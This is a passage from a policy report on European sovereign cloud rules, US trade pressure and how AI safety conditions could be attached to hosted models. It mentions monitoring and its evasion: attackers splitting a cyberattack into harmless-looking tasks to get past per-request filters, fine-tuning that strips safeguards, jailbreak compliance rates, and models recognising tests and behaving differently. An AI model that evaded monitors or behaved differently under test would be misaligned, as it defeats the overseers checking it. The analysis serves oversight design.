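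The division between European cloud providers and companies that use US providers helps explain why France's position has not won easily. A cloud provider such as Scaleway gains from strict rules for everyone, while a bank or telecoms company that runs on Microsoft or AWS would have to pay to switch.

### American pressure, with dates

The US government opposed these rules before the current trade dispute. The US Trade Representative, who negotiates for the president, has listed both SecNumCloud and the EUCS in yearly reports on foreign trade barriers. The warnings became more forceful in 2025:

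- 21 February 2025: President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs and other measures against foreign governments that tax or regulate American technology companies in ways his administration considers unfair.
- 21 August 2025: the EU and the United States issued a joint statement on trade in which both promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Neither side named cloud rules.
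- 25 August 2025: Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital rules discriminate against American companies.
- 16 December 2025: the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets. They included Capgemini, which owns half of Bleu, SAP, which owns Delos, and the French AI company Mistral.

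The four concerned digital regulation in general, and the main grievances were digital taxes and the EU's rules for large online platforms. All four came after March 2024, so they cannot explain why the EUCS lost its immunity requirement. Opposition within Europe explains that decision better.

The threats of retaliation may have influenced CADA. The Commission went ahead with the proposal despite them, but left the lowest level, and probably the second, open to American companies. It has not said it did this to avoid retaliation, and the member states' long-standing disagreement would be reason enough to compromise.

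The US government also weakened its own case. Nine days after the Commission presented CADA, the export directive against Anthropic's models cut off customers worldwide. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* judged that the episode drew more attention to European dependence than any policy document could have.

### Whether an ally should face the same test as an adversary

Some European officials think it is wrong to apply Europe's rules for China to the United States. Latombe, who chaired the National Assembly's inquiry, reported that the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, had made this argument to the inquiry's members in Brussels. By his account, DG Connect considers discriminatory measures against the Americans difficult because they remain close allies, whereas China is an adversary. This account is second-hand and concerned network equipment such as routers,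 but the same reasoning would apply to cloud services.

Strubel said under oath that it was a mistake to divide countries into allies and adversaries. He argued that a government should ask how any foreign state, hostile or not, could put pressure on it through laws that give Europeans no recourse. He did not equate the United States with China, and stressed that the United States is formally an ally. But he said that some technology choices commit a country for 20 or 30 years, and that nothing guarantees today's alliances will last that long. He gave the example of France's 2019 5G law, which he said was aimed at any non-European interference and not at Huawei.

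His argument has two strengths. Officials can read a foreign law, but they can only guess at a government's future intentions. Allies also do use their leverage, as the US showed when it sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court.

This argument shows that a government has leverage, but not how likely it is to use it. A state with a limited budget should normally spend more on protection against a hostile power than against a friendly one. The argument's appeal to a long time horizon is also more convincing for telecoms networks than for cloud contracts, which usually last a few years. But customers can stay much longer than they planned, as the French health data platform did with Microsoft.

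Taken literally, the test could exclude almost every provider, since Canada and many other friendly countries can also order companies to hand over data. Even within the EU, a judge in one member state has been able since August 2026 to order a provider in another to produce electronic evidence. Strubel's point about recourse answers this objection, because a French company can contest such an order under EU law that France helped to write, and ultimately before EU judges, but has no comparable influence over American law.

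CADA comes close to writing Strubel's test into law. It does not mention alliances. A provider from outside the EU can reach level 3 only if the Commission recognises its home country, which must meet six conditions:

- It has an EU decision accepting its protection of personal data.
- It cannot use its control over a provider to obtain non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU rules.
- It cannot force a provider to interrupt or degrade a service, or to apply sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise.
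- It does not restrict the provider's supply of advanced technology.
- It keeps its cloud market open to European providers.
- It gives them equivalent access to public contracts.

The United States currently meets the first condition. It would have great difficulty meeting the next three because of the CLOUD Act, its sanctions and its export controls.

Level 1, the lowest, instead requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reporting since 2021, so Chinese-owned clouds would probably fail even this level, while American ones would pass. CADA would therefore treat the two countries differently, as DG Connect wanted, but based on their laws.

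The Commission's decisions to recognise countries could still be political. The Commission would need the support of a committee of member states, but it would not have to consult the public or publish its reasoning. Irion and Warso want to make both compulsory. If the Commission recognised the United States as part of a trade deal, American-owned providers could apply for level 3, and only level 4 would still exclude them.

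## Which AI safety conditions could a cloud scheme of this kind carry?

No sovereign cloud scheme yet contains an AI safety condition. SecNumCloud, Germany's C3A, the EU's Cloud Sovereignty Framework and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) protect customers' data and keep services running, but they do not cover whether an AI model is safe to offer. The rest of this section is therefore an analysis of how their tools could be adapted.

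Such a scheme could most easily include conditions on how an operator handles a model: which version the operator installs, who can copy the model, whom the operator tells about an incident and how fast the operator can remove the model. The scheme is less suited to judging whether a model is dangerous, because that requires specialised tests that cloud evaluators do not run.

### What the schemes say about AI today

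ANSSI's SecNumCloud 3.2 dates from March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has chapters on encryption, buildings, staff, suppliers and incidents, but none on AI. C3A is newer, but *C3A*, a summary on the software architecture site arc42, lists only strategic, legal, data, operational, supply chain and technology sovereignty. The EU framework has a data and AI objective, which rates who controls the data and AI.

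CADA's main rule on AI models concerns data. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), auditors at levels 2 to 4 would examine whether certain data may be used to train or fine-tune models. A dangerous model could pass if its supplier followed that rule. When it presented CADA, the European Commission left safety to the EU AI Act, which it said protects health, safety and fundamental rights but does not cover sovereignty.

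Irion and Warso criticise CADA for treating dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security. An information-security approach would suit some AI conditions, such as protecting a model from theft, but would not cover the harm an authorised user could do with the model.

Germany already has a cloud catalogue with AI criteria, although it is not a sovereignty scheme. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, known as AIC4, adds requirements to the C5 security catalogue for services that use machine learning. These requirements cover robustness, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias, from development to operation. AIC4 shows that auditors can examine a model as part of a cloud service. But its listed areas do not include the main concern with frontier models, which is dangerous abilities such as helping a user build a biological weapon.

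### From cloud clauses to model conditions

The idea of using cloud companies to enforce AI rules predates these proposals. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that companies renting out computing power could act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. These companies could secure models and infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by restricting access.

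A local operator such as S3NS is in some ways a better intermediary than a hyperscaler such as Google Cloud, which would have to check its own company's model. S3NS belongs to another company, but it depends on Google's technology, so it also has a commercial reason not to reject Google's products.

The table matches five SecNumCloud tools with possible AI conditions.

| Cloud tool | AI safety condition | What the operator can check | What needs the lab's cooperation | What nobody can yet verify well |
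|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Proof of testing before a model enters the catalogue | That the installed files match the tested version | Test results and early access for outside evaluators | That the tests found every dangerous ability |
| Supplier audit | Protection of model weights | Access to its own copy, and traffic leaving its data centres | Security of the lab's copies | That nobody has already stolen a copy |
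| Change review | Review when a model is replaced | Differences in answers to a fixed set of questions | An account of what changed in training | Effects of the change outside those questions |
| Incident notice | Reporting of serious incidents | Break-ins, stolen accounts and blocked requests | Warnings about incidents at other customers | Harm that occurs outside the cloud |
| Withdrawal | Removal of a model | That it has stopped the model and deleted its copy | A safe replacement | That no copy survives elsewhere |

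Before a model was admitted, the lab would have to show that it had tested the model for specified dangers, and an outside evaluator would repeat some of the tests. S3NS could compare a digital fingerprint of the delivered files with that of the tested version, which would stop a lab from submitting one model for testing and delivering another.

The results would be harder to interpret. A test can prove that a model can do something, but not that it can't, because a more skilled tester might succeed where others failed. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. A catalogue listing should therefore certify which tests were run and what they found, not that the model is safe.

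**Protecting the weights.** A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab cannot recall the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack model weights. Delivering a model to S3NS or Bleu creates another copy of the weights to defend.

SecNumCloud already helps protect model weights from theft, since it requires the operator to supervise remote maintenance and be able to inspect outgoing traffic. An operator could also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Ordinary text answers would still get through, because they are tiny compared with the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which take up a terabyte when stored at one byte per parameter.

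The lab would also want protection from the operator's own staff. Confidential computing could let S3NS run the model without being able to read its weights. But S3NS would then find it harder to inspect what it was running, and Strubel, the head of ANSSI, does not yet consider the technology reliable enough.

ANSSI's standard already has chapters on changes to suppliers' services and on checking applications after a platform change. An AI version would have to define which changes to a model require review. A lab can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by rewriting its standing instructions or adjusting the filters around it, so a rule that covered only retrained models would not apply if a lab loosened its filters.

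**Reporting incidents.** A cloud scheme could adopt the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A lab that has signed the code must send a first report within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach (such as the theft of model weights), and ten days of a death. The lab may not know about an incident in an isolated cloud, so the scheme would also have to require the cloud's operator to report incidents.

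**Removing a model.** ANSSI can narrow the scope of a qualification, so in principle it could exclude one model and leave the rest of S3NS's service qualified. But a provider has at least a month to respond before ANSSI withdraws a qualification, and that is too slow if attackers are using a model. The contract between the operator and its customers would need to allow immediate suspension, with the hearing afterwards.

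CADA's penalty would be more visible, because the European Commission would keep a public register of recognised services and show any revocation there for five years. A similar register for AI models would alert buyers elsewhere in Europe to a revocation.

### Running a model and training one

All these conditions concern running a finished model. Training one takes far more computing power, as the European Parliamentary Research Service explains, while a small model can run on an ordinary computer. An operator that runs a model from its own catalogue knows exactly which model it is running. When it rents out chips for training, it sees how many the customer uses and for how long, but not what the customer is training the model to do.

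Those records could still reveal a very large training run. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, the chip S3NS offers, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. Reaching the threshold would therefore take about 290,000 chip-days, which is more than nine months with a thousand chips or about a century with eight. A customer could not do this on a small allocation, but it could split the work among several providers to make the run harder to notice.

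Heim and colleagues focused mainly on such large runs. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report large training runs. Checking what happened inside a run is harder. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described several methods, including security features in chips and separate monitoring devices, but warned that many of these technologies still had to be built or tested under attack.

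A French condition on large training runs would have little effect for now. The largest labs train in their own data centres or on hyperscalers' clouds, and do not need a SecNumCloud qualification to do so. The scheme's power comes from state bodies that buy finished services.

Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model a little further on its own data, is more relevant to those buyers. It can remove a model's safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. An operator could require customers to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, or could run the tests itself before putting the altered model into service. A computing threshold would not cover fine-tuning, which uses too little computing power.

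### A new frontier model at S3NS

S3NS has a procedure for adding cloud services that could be a basis for testing AI models. According to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Google delivers the service to S3NS's infrastructure, training and a security assessment follow, and ANSSI qualifies the addition before S3NS opens it to customers. Cyprien Falque, the head of S3NS, said this used to take about six months and should now take about one, because ANSSI had agreed to a more flexible procedure.

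Thales (2026) expected Vertex AI, Google's platform for using AI models, to be available on S3NS from the third quarter of 2026. According to Patience, the platform's catalogue would at first contain only open models, whose weights anyone can download, and Google's own Gemini models would follow at an unspecified date.

Suppose Google releases a new version of Gemini on 1 March and offers it to S3NS the same day. Under a safety condition, the work could be divided as follows. The testing durations are estimates, since nobody has run such a procedure.

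1. Google tests the model for dangerous abilities before 1 March. Because it has signed the Code of Practice, it also owes the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release.
2. Google delivers the weights and filters to S3NS's quarantine zone. S3NS confirms within hours that they match the version Google tested.
3. Outside evaluators spend two to four weeks on tests that need specialists. In France this could fall to INESIA, a network the government created in January 2025 to evaluate AI. It brings together ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and the state's digital regulation experts at PEReN.
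4. During the same weeks, S3NS checks that the filters work without a connection to Google and that it can shut the model down. These tests take a few days.
5. ANSSI reviews the security of the installation and the evaluators' report, and S3NS opens the model to customers in early April.

This schedule works only if the evaluators and S3NS work in parallel and ANSSI keeps to the one-month pace. If S3NS started only after the evaluators finished, customers would wait until late April or May. If ANSSI took six months, as it used to, the model would arrive in September.

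Google would probably replace a model before a six-month review of it ended, since leading labs release new models every few months. At one release every four months, Google would release nine models during a single three-year qualification. ANSSI would do better to qualify S3NS's procedure for admitting models, then check a sample of S3NS's decisions in the yearly audit. That would require more trust in the operator than SecNumCloud does today.

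Not every update needs the full procedure. When the next one arrives in July, its content should decide the route:

- A filter that only blocks more requests could go live within a day or two, after S3NS has checked the code and confirmed that normal work continues.
- A retrained version of the same model would repeat the fixed tests, and outside evaluators would step in only if its abilities or refusals had changed noticeably.
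- A new model would start again from the beginning.

The Code of Practice similarly allows lighter evaluation of a model that is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough. But the lab knows best how much has changed, and it has an interest in calling the change small.

The condition would also have a large gap, because S3NS customers can already install models themselves in containers on rented H100 chips, according to Patience. A ministry could download an open model that had failed the catalogue test and run it on the same qualified cloud. To close the gap, the state would have to apply the condition to its own ministries as users, since S3NS could not inspect every container without reading its customers' work. The test would be more effective for a closed model such as Gemini, because customers could get an isolated copy only from an operator that Google had supplied.

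### When isolation hides misuse

SecNumCloud keeps customers' data away from the American supplier. For an AI model, this data includes the questions users ask, which are the lab's best evidence of misuse.

Labs use filters that check individual requests and answers for misuse and can block them immediately. Investigators also look for patterns across many requests and accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually, so a filter that read one request at a time could easily have missed them.

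Isolation leaves the first method largely intact, because the lab can deliver the filters with the model, but it weakens the second. Google would not see requests made at S3NS, so it could not connect them with suspicious activity in its ordinary cloud. S3NS would see only its own part of a campaign.

Ordinary clouds already compromise between keeping prompts private and monitoring for abuse. As of 2025, Microsoft could keep prompts sent to OpenAI's models on Azure for up to 30 days so that staff could investigate suspected abuse, but approved customers could opt out. Amazon's Bedrock service ran models from several labs without showing those labs customers' prompts, and AWS used automated tools to detect abuse. The host can therefore take over monitoring from the lab. But in both cases an American hyperscaler did the monitoring, which SecNumCloud is meant to prevent. S3NS and Bleu have not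 announced who would look for misuse of AI models on their clouds.

As the operator, S3NS is the obvious candidate to review suspicious requests. It could store them in France and let a small vetted team examine them. It could then send Google a description of any new attack method, with names and documents removed. Such a report would fit SecNumCloud's existing controls on outgoing information.

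This would work less well for the most sensitive users. A police service may not want S3NS's staff to read its questions, and a description without the original text may be too vague for Google to reproduce the attack. Such a customer could keep the logs itself and report incidents directly to ANSSI, but a customer that was misusing the model would have no reason to report it.

The danger is smaller than on a public chatbot because the operator knows its customers. S3NS had just over seventy customers in April 2026, according to Thales. Anonymous criminals cannot simply open an account, so the main risks are dishonest employees and stolen passwords. Isolation is therefore easier to justify for a ministry with a few hundred identified users than for a service open to any company with a credit card.

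Isolation also slows repairs. If someone discovers a way round Gemini's safeguards, Google can fix its own cloud within hours, while S3NS has to quarantine the fix first. An emergency channel would shorten the delay, but if Google could install changes directly, the US government could order it to disable the model through the same channel. S3NS should therefore keep the final decision on each fix and set itself a deadline, such as 24 hours, to install it or suspend the model.

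The June 2026 freeze of Anthropic's models, apparently prompted by worry about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, shows both sides of this choice. A copy run by a local operator would have stayed available to European customers. But if the worry was justified, it would also have left a vulnerable model in service after its maker had withdrawn it. Such an operator would need someone in Europe who could judge the danger quickly and independently.

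According to arc42, C3A's criteria include keeping the service running when the provider disconnects all networks outside the EU, with a yearly trial. A useful AI version of this test could check that the model's filters and logs also keep working, because some safeguards may depend on a separate model on the lab's servers and would be lost on disconnection.

CADA could make it harder to share warnings. The law firm William Fry notes that even level 1, the lowest, would exclude foreign-controlled providers that must report unexploited vulnerabilities to authorities outside the EU. The rule targets software flaws, but a method of bypassing an AI model's safeguards might also count as a vulnerability. If the United States required labs to report such methods to its government, an American provider covered by that law could be excluded even from level 1.

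### Whether France could impose such conditions

ANSSI's legal task is to protect information systems, so it could reasonably extend SecNumCloud to cover the theft of model weights, tampered models and inputs designed to make a model reveal data. It already published security advice on generative AI systems in April 2024. Testing whether a model helps users make a biological weapon is much further from ANSSI's task, and has little to do with the purpose of article 31 of the SREN law, which is to protect sensitive state data.

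SecNumCloud's vague clause on EU values is a weak basis for AI safety conditions, and ANSSI is not known to have used it to refuse a service because of an AI model. A new law or decree that named the required tests would be easier to defend.

EU law is the larger obstacle, because the AI Act already regulates the same models. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to a timetable from ITM (2025), a German institute for information law. Labs have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

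Labs whose models pose systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a lab that does not sign must show compliance another way. The Commission can demand information, order a lab to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

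Four of the five cloud tools therefore have a close counterpart in EU law. The fifth, change review, has a partial one, since signatories must keep their risk reports up to date. The main additions a French scheme could make are requiring approval before a model enters the catalogue and binding the operator that holds the European copy. The AI Act lets a lab release a model without a licence, and its duties for these models fall mainly on the lab.

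Both additions could face a legal challenge. The AI Act is meant to give Europe one set of rules, and its first recital says member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. If France banned an untested model from its whole market, it would probably lose in court.

A condition on what the state buys has a better chance. Public buyers may set requirements that are related and proportionate to the purchase, and a ministry can plausibly say it wants a model whose safety someone has checked. The same test would apply to Mistral and Google, so it would avoid the objection made to SecNumCloud's ownership caps, that they discriminate against foreign companies. A court might still treat a rule for every state body as market regulation rather than purchasing, particularly if the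 rule required tests that the AI Act does not. France would face less legal risk if it asked labs for the evidence they already prepare for the AI Office and limited its own tests to the copy the operator hosts. It would have the most freedom in defence and national security, which the AI Act excludes.

CADA offers two routes at European level. The Commission could amend the criteria for the four levels through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. It would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months, which is often enough to follow changes in AI. But EU law allows delegated acts to change only non-essential parts of a law, and a lab could argue that a safety test has no place in a sovereignty framework. Parliament and the Council could avoid this dispute by adding the test to CADA itself while they are still negotiating it.

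The other route is joint purchasing, in which the European Commission proposes to buy cloud services and AI systems on behalf of national authorities once at least two member states have signed an agreement with it. Such a tender could require proof of testing, access for evaluators and a right to suspend the model, without changing SecNumCloud or the criteria for CADA's levels. These conditions would bind only the companies that wanted the contract. However, the Commission expects private companies in regulated industries to copy public buyers' cloud requirements, and if they also copied the AI conditions, those conditions would reach a larger market than the tender.

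## Would the companies that build frontier models accept and keep such conditions?

A frontier lab would probably accept conditions on how a French operator runs its model, because it could meet them in France without changing what it sells elsewhere. It would resist conditions on how it trains the model, since those affect every customer. Conditions on testing fall between these two, because France alone buys too little to make a lab accept them, but the labs already do much of the testing that a condition might require.

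### Why Google and Microsoft accepted the French terms

Neither company has published its reasoning, but the incentives are fairly clear. Supplying a local operator gave them access to business that French law reserves for qualified clouds. The operator pays them for the technology and also pays for the data centres and staff. They did not have to change their products in other countries.

An AI safety condition would give labs protected demand only if the state also reserved some purchases for approved models. Otherwise a lab that refused the condition could keep selling to the same ministries, and accepting it would be a burden with no reward. Google would benefit more than other labs from licence income, because it earns money from S3NS's whole cloud and can add Gemini to it. A lab without a cloud business, such as Anthropic, would have to hand over a copy of its weights in return for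 model fees alone.

Whether the lab could keep its product unchanged elsewhere depends on the condition. S3NS can store logs, guard the weights and remove a model without affecting anyone outside its cloud. Safety filters are also easy to vary by country, because they run separately from the model. Tests are harder to confine to France, since a bad result would raise doubts about the same model everywhere. A rule on training, such as excluding certain virology papers from the data, would change the model itself, so the lab would have to train a separate model for Europe, apply the rule worldwide or leave the European market.

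The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to companies applying an EU rule worldwide because splitting the product would cost more than complying. This requires a market too valuable to abandon, and French qualified cloud is not one. If a test required only by France cost a lab €1 million per model, a lab releasing three models a year would spend €3 million on it annually. That is about a seventh of the €22 million that French public bodies spent on qualified services through UGAP in 2025, and little of that money went to AI models.

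### Buying models, running them and training them

A state's bargaining power depends on what it provides to the lab.

| The state's position | What the lab loses by leaving | What the state loses if the lab leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of access to models | Sales to public bodies | Its staff's access to that lab's models |
| Host of computers that run models | Customers who need a locally run copy | A copy that a local operator controls and can keep running after a cut-off |
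| Host of computers that train models | Sites and power that take years to replace | Investment, and a chance to impose conditions before release |

France would have much more influence as a buyer if it acted with other European governments. Klaba, the head of OVHcloud, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that Europe's public sector spends about €10 billion a year with AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google. This is a competitor's estimate and covers all cloud services. Even €10 billion a year is modest for these companies. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

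Europe also has little capacity to run models. *Compute Forecast* (2026), by Europe 2031, a group that writes scenarios about Europe's future with AI, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 5 percent and forecasts about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, so Europe's share would be around 850,000.

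No public figure exists for the AI capacity of France's qualified clouds. S3NS rents H100s in groups of eight, which one customer found expensive for small jobs, according to Patience. Lucas, the head of Scaleway, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that French data centres had no spare capacity for 2026 and 2027, so expansion will be slow.

A lab that refused to supply S3NS would lose few sales, since it could serve most French companies from an ordinary data centre in Ireland or Germany. The French state would lose more. Its ministries could still use the lab's model for routine work, but they would have no qualified copy for sensitive data and no protection if the US government ordered a cut-off.

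A country that hosts training could in theory demand the strictest conditions, because the lab needs data centres before the model exists. But almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. Europe's bargaining position could improve because American projects face political opposition and growing limits on grid connections and permits.

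French projects face delays too. Lucas knew of at least five projects, each above 100 megawatts, that were waiting for permits. Together they would nearly double the country's capacity. He expected the process to take at least two years. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 gigawatts of AI capacity in Europe by 2031, 37 percent of it in France. That would give France nearly 8 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of the world total, if companies build most of what they have announced.

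The timing of a condition would matter as much as the capacity. A lab can choose another country before construction, but once it has paid for the buildings and grid connection, it would lose months or years of computing by leaving. A government could use that leverage to add new demands, but later investors would take this into account.

The owners of the hardware are also in a strong position. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI, so they can move a large training run to another country more easily than a small cloud company could. If a frontier lab left, a data centre in the host state might still find other tenants, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power does not go to frontier models.

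This would be harder for the AI gigafactories, the very large data centres that the EU wants to support with public money. The think tank interface argues that their success depends on demand, and that one way to secure it is to sign up one or a few customers with very high computing needs. If a site were built around a single lab, that lab would have more bargaining power than the public partners, because its departure would leave them with an expensive, unused data centre.

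For now, France can bargain most effectively over the running of models, because it has an operator with an approved cloud and the conditions that suit this position are the easiest for a lab to meet.

### How labs have responded to European rules

AI companies have withheld products from Europe several times. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later with an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information.

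Meta held out for longer. Its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images, released in September 2024, excluded people and companies based in the EU. The licence for Llama 4 did the same in April 2025. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, and was in a dispute with regulators over training its models on European users' posts.

OpenAI and Google could largely settle their disputes with notices and settings for European users, while Meta's dispute was about the data used to train its model. These cases fit the expectation that labs accept local changes more readily than changes to training, but three cases are too few to prove a pattern, and none was about dangerous abilities.

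A lab can also accept only some of the rules. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI had 26 early signatories, according to Euronews (2025). Among the larger AI companies, the responses were:

- Signed in full: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.
- Signed only the safety and security chapter: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.
- Refused: Meta, which said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".
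- Not on the list in European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*: the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

xAI's choice is encouraging for safety conditions. The company said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. A French condition limited to safety would avoid the part of the code that xAI disliked most. It might not win over Meta, which objected to the code as a whole.

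Companies could also respond less visibly, by offering Europe a weaker product. When Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch, it offered only text chat at first. S3NS customers could face something similar if Google met every condition for one version of Gemini and then did not supply the next. ANSSI could withdraw its approval of the old version, but that would only leave customers with less. To keep its customers from falling behind, S3NS would need a contract that obliged Google to deliver each new version within a fixed time of its general release.

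A company can also ask Washington for help. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he would work with President Trump to push back against governments that target American companies. The US government has since threatened tariffs over European digital rules. A lab might not need help with a small purchasing condition, and Washington might not care about one. A condition on training would be more likely to draw opposition, because it would change the product Americans use.

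### Where a condition would match existing practice

Many plausible conditions would add little burden for the labs because they already meet them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes such frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers.

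Labs also let governments test their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute on access to their models before release. Later that year, the American institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. If France accepted the results of such tests and the reports labs send to the EU's AI Office, a lab could meet the condition mostly with documents it already has.

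The labs' record of keeping voluntary promises is less reassuring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

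A binding condition would therefore be most useful when competition tempts a lab to release early, which is also when the lab would most want to avoid it. Government testers under the 2024 agreements could advise a lab but not stop a release. A French rule that kept a model out of the S3NS catalogue until the evidence arrived would go further, although the lab could still release the model everywhere else. The delay would cost the lab a few weeks of sales to a small group of customers, which seems tolerable.

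### What ministries would use instead

If Google or Anthropic refused, ministries could turn to Mistral or to open-weight models. Mistral is the easier choice for France. It has signed the Code of Practice, and one of its models already runs on Outscale's qualified cloud. A French company also has more to lose than an American one by abandoning the French state, so Mistral would find it harder than Google to walk away from a safety condition. However, Mistral's models perform worse than the best American ones.

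Open-weight models protect well against a cut-off but are harder to hold to a safety condition. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have no contract with the operator. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

Switching could therefore make the state's AI less safe. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and the models tested are now old. The result still shows how much safeguards can differ between models that a ministry might treat as interchangeable.

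The danger inside a ministry is limited, because its users are identified employees and a weaker model is less useful for causing serious harm. But a condition that applied only to closed models would give ministries a reason to choose untested models. If the state required the same evidence for every model its staff use, the operator or a public laboratory would have to test open models whose developers did not cooperate.

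### When the lab's own government objects

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that the US government may contest limits on a model even when an American lab supports them. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. On 3 March 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon cancelled its Anthropic contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

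Anthropic kept its restrictions, although it told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Pentagon also found it hard to do without Claude. It banned other contractors from using the model but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have reached different results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim", but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law.

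The majority's reasoning in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the supplier's influence over its product. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. A disagreement over whether the terms covered a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

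CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority looked at what Anthropic does, not why, and did not require proof of bad intentions. Judge Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant the law for deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

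The government also claimed that Anthropic could control how the military used Claude. Anthropic replied that it has no kill switch and no access to Claude once the military has deployed it, according to Miller and Swift's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (2026). Both sides could be partly right, because a refusal that a lab trains into a model stays in the weights after the lab loses access. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the Pentagon's decision was justified simply because AI tools are unpredictable and the government didn't trust the supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

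The Pentagon's worry about Anthropic resembles ANSSI's worry about American cloud suppliers. In both cases, a government decided that a supplier's continuing influence was a security risk, whatever the supplier intended. European officials can fairly point out that the United States applied this reasoning to one of its own companies.

The ruling could also make labs more reluctant to accept a French rule on training. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse certain cyberattack tasks to qualify in France, and sold the same model to the US military, the Pentagon could treat that refusal as a supply-chain risk under the majority's reading, even though France had required it. Anthropic could build a separate version for the military, at extra cost, or reject the French rule. A condition on how S3NS stores logs or removes a model would not create this problem, since it would not change the model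 the Pentagon uses.

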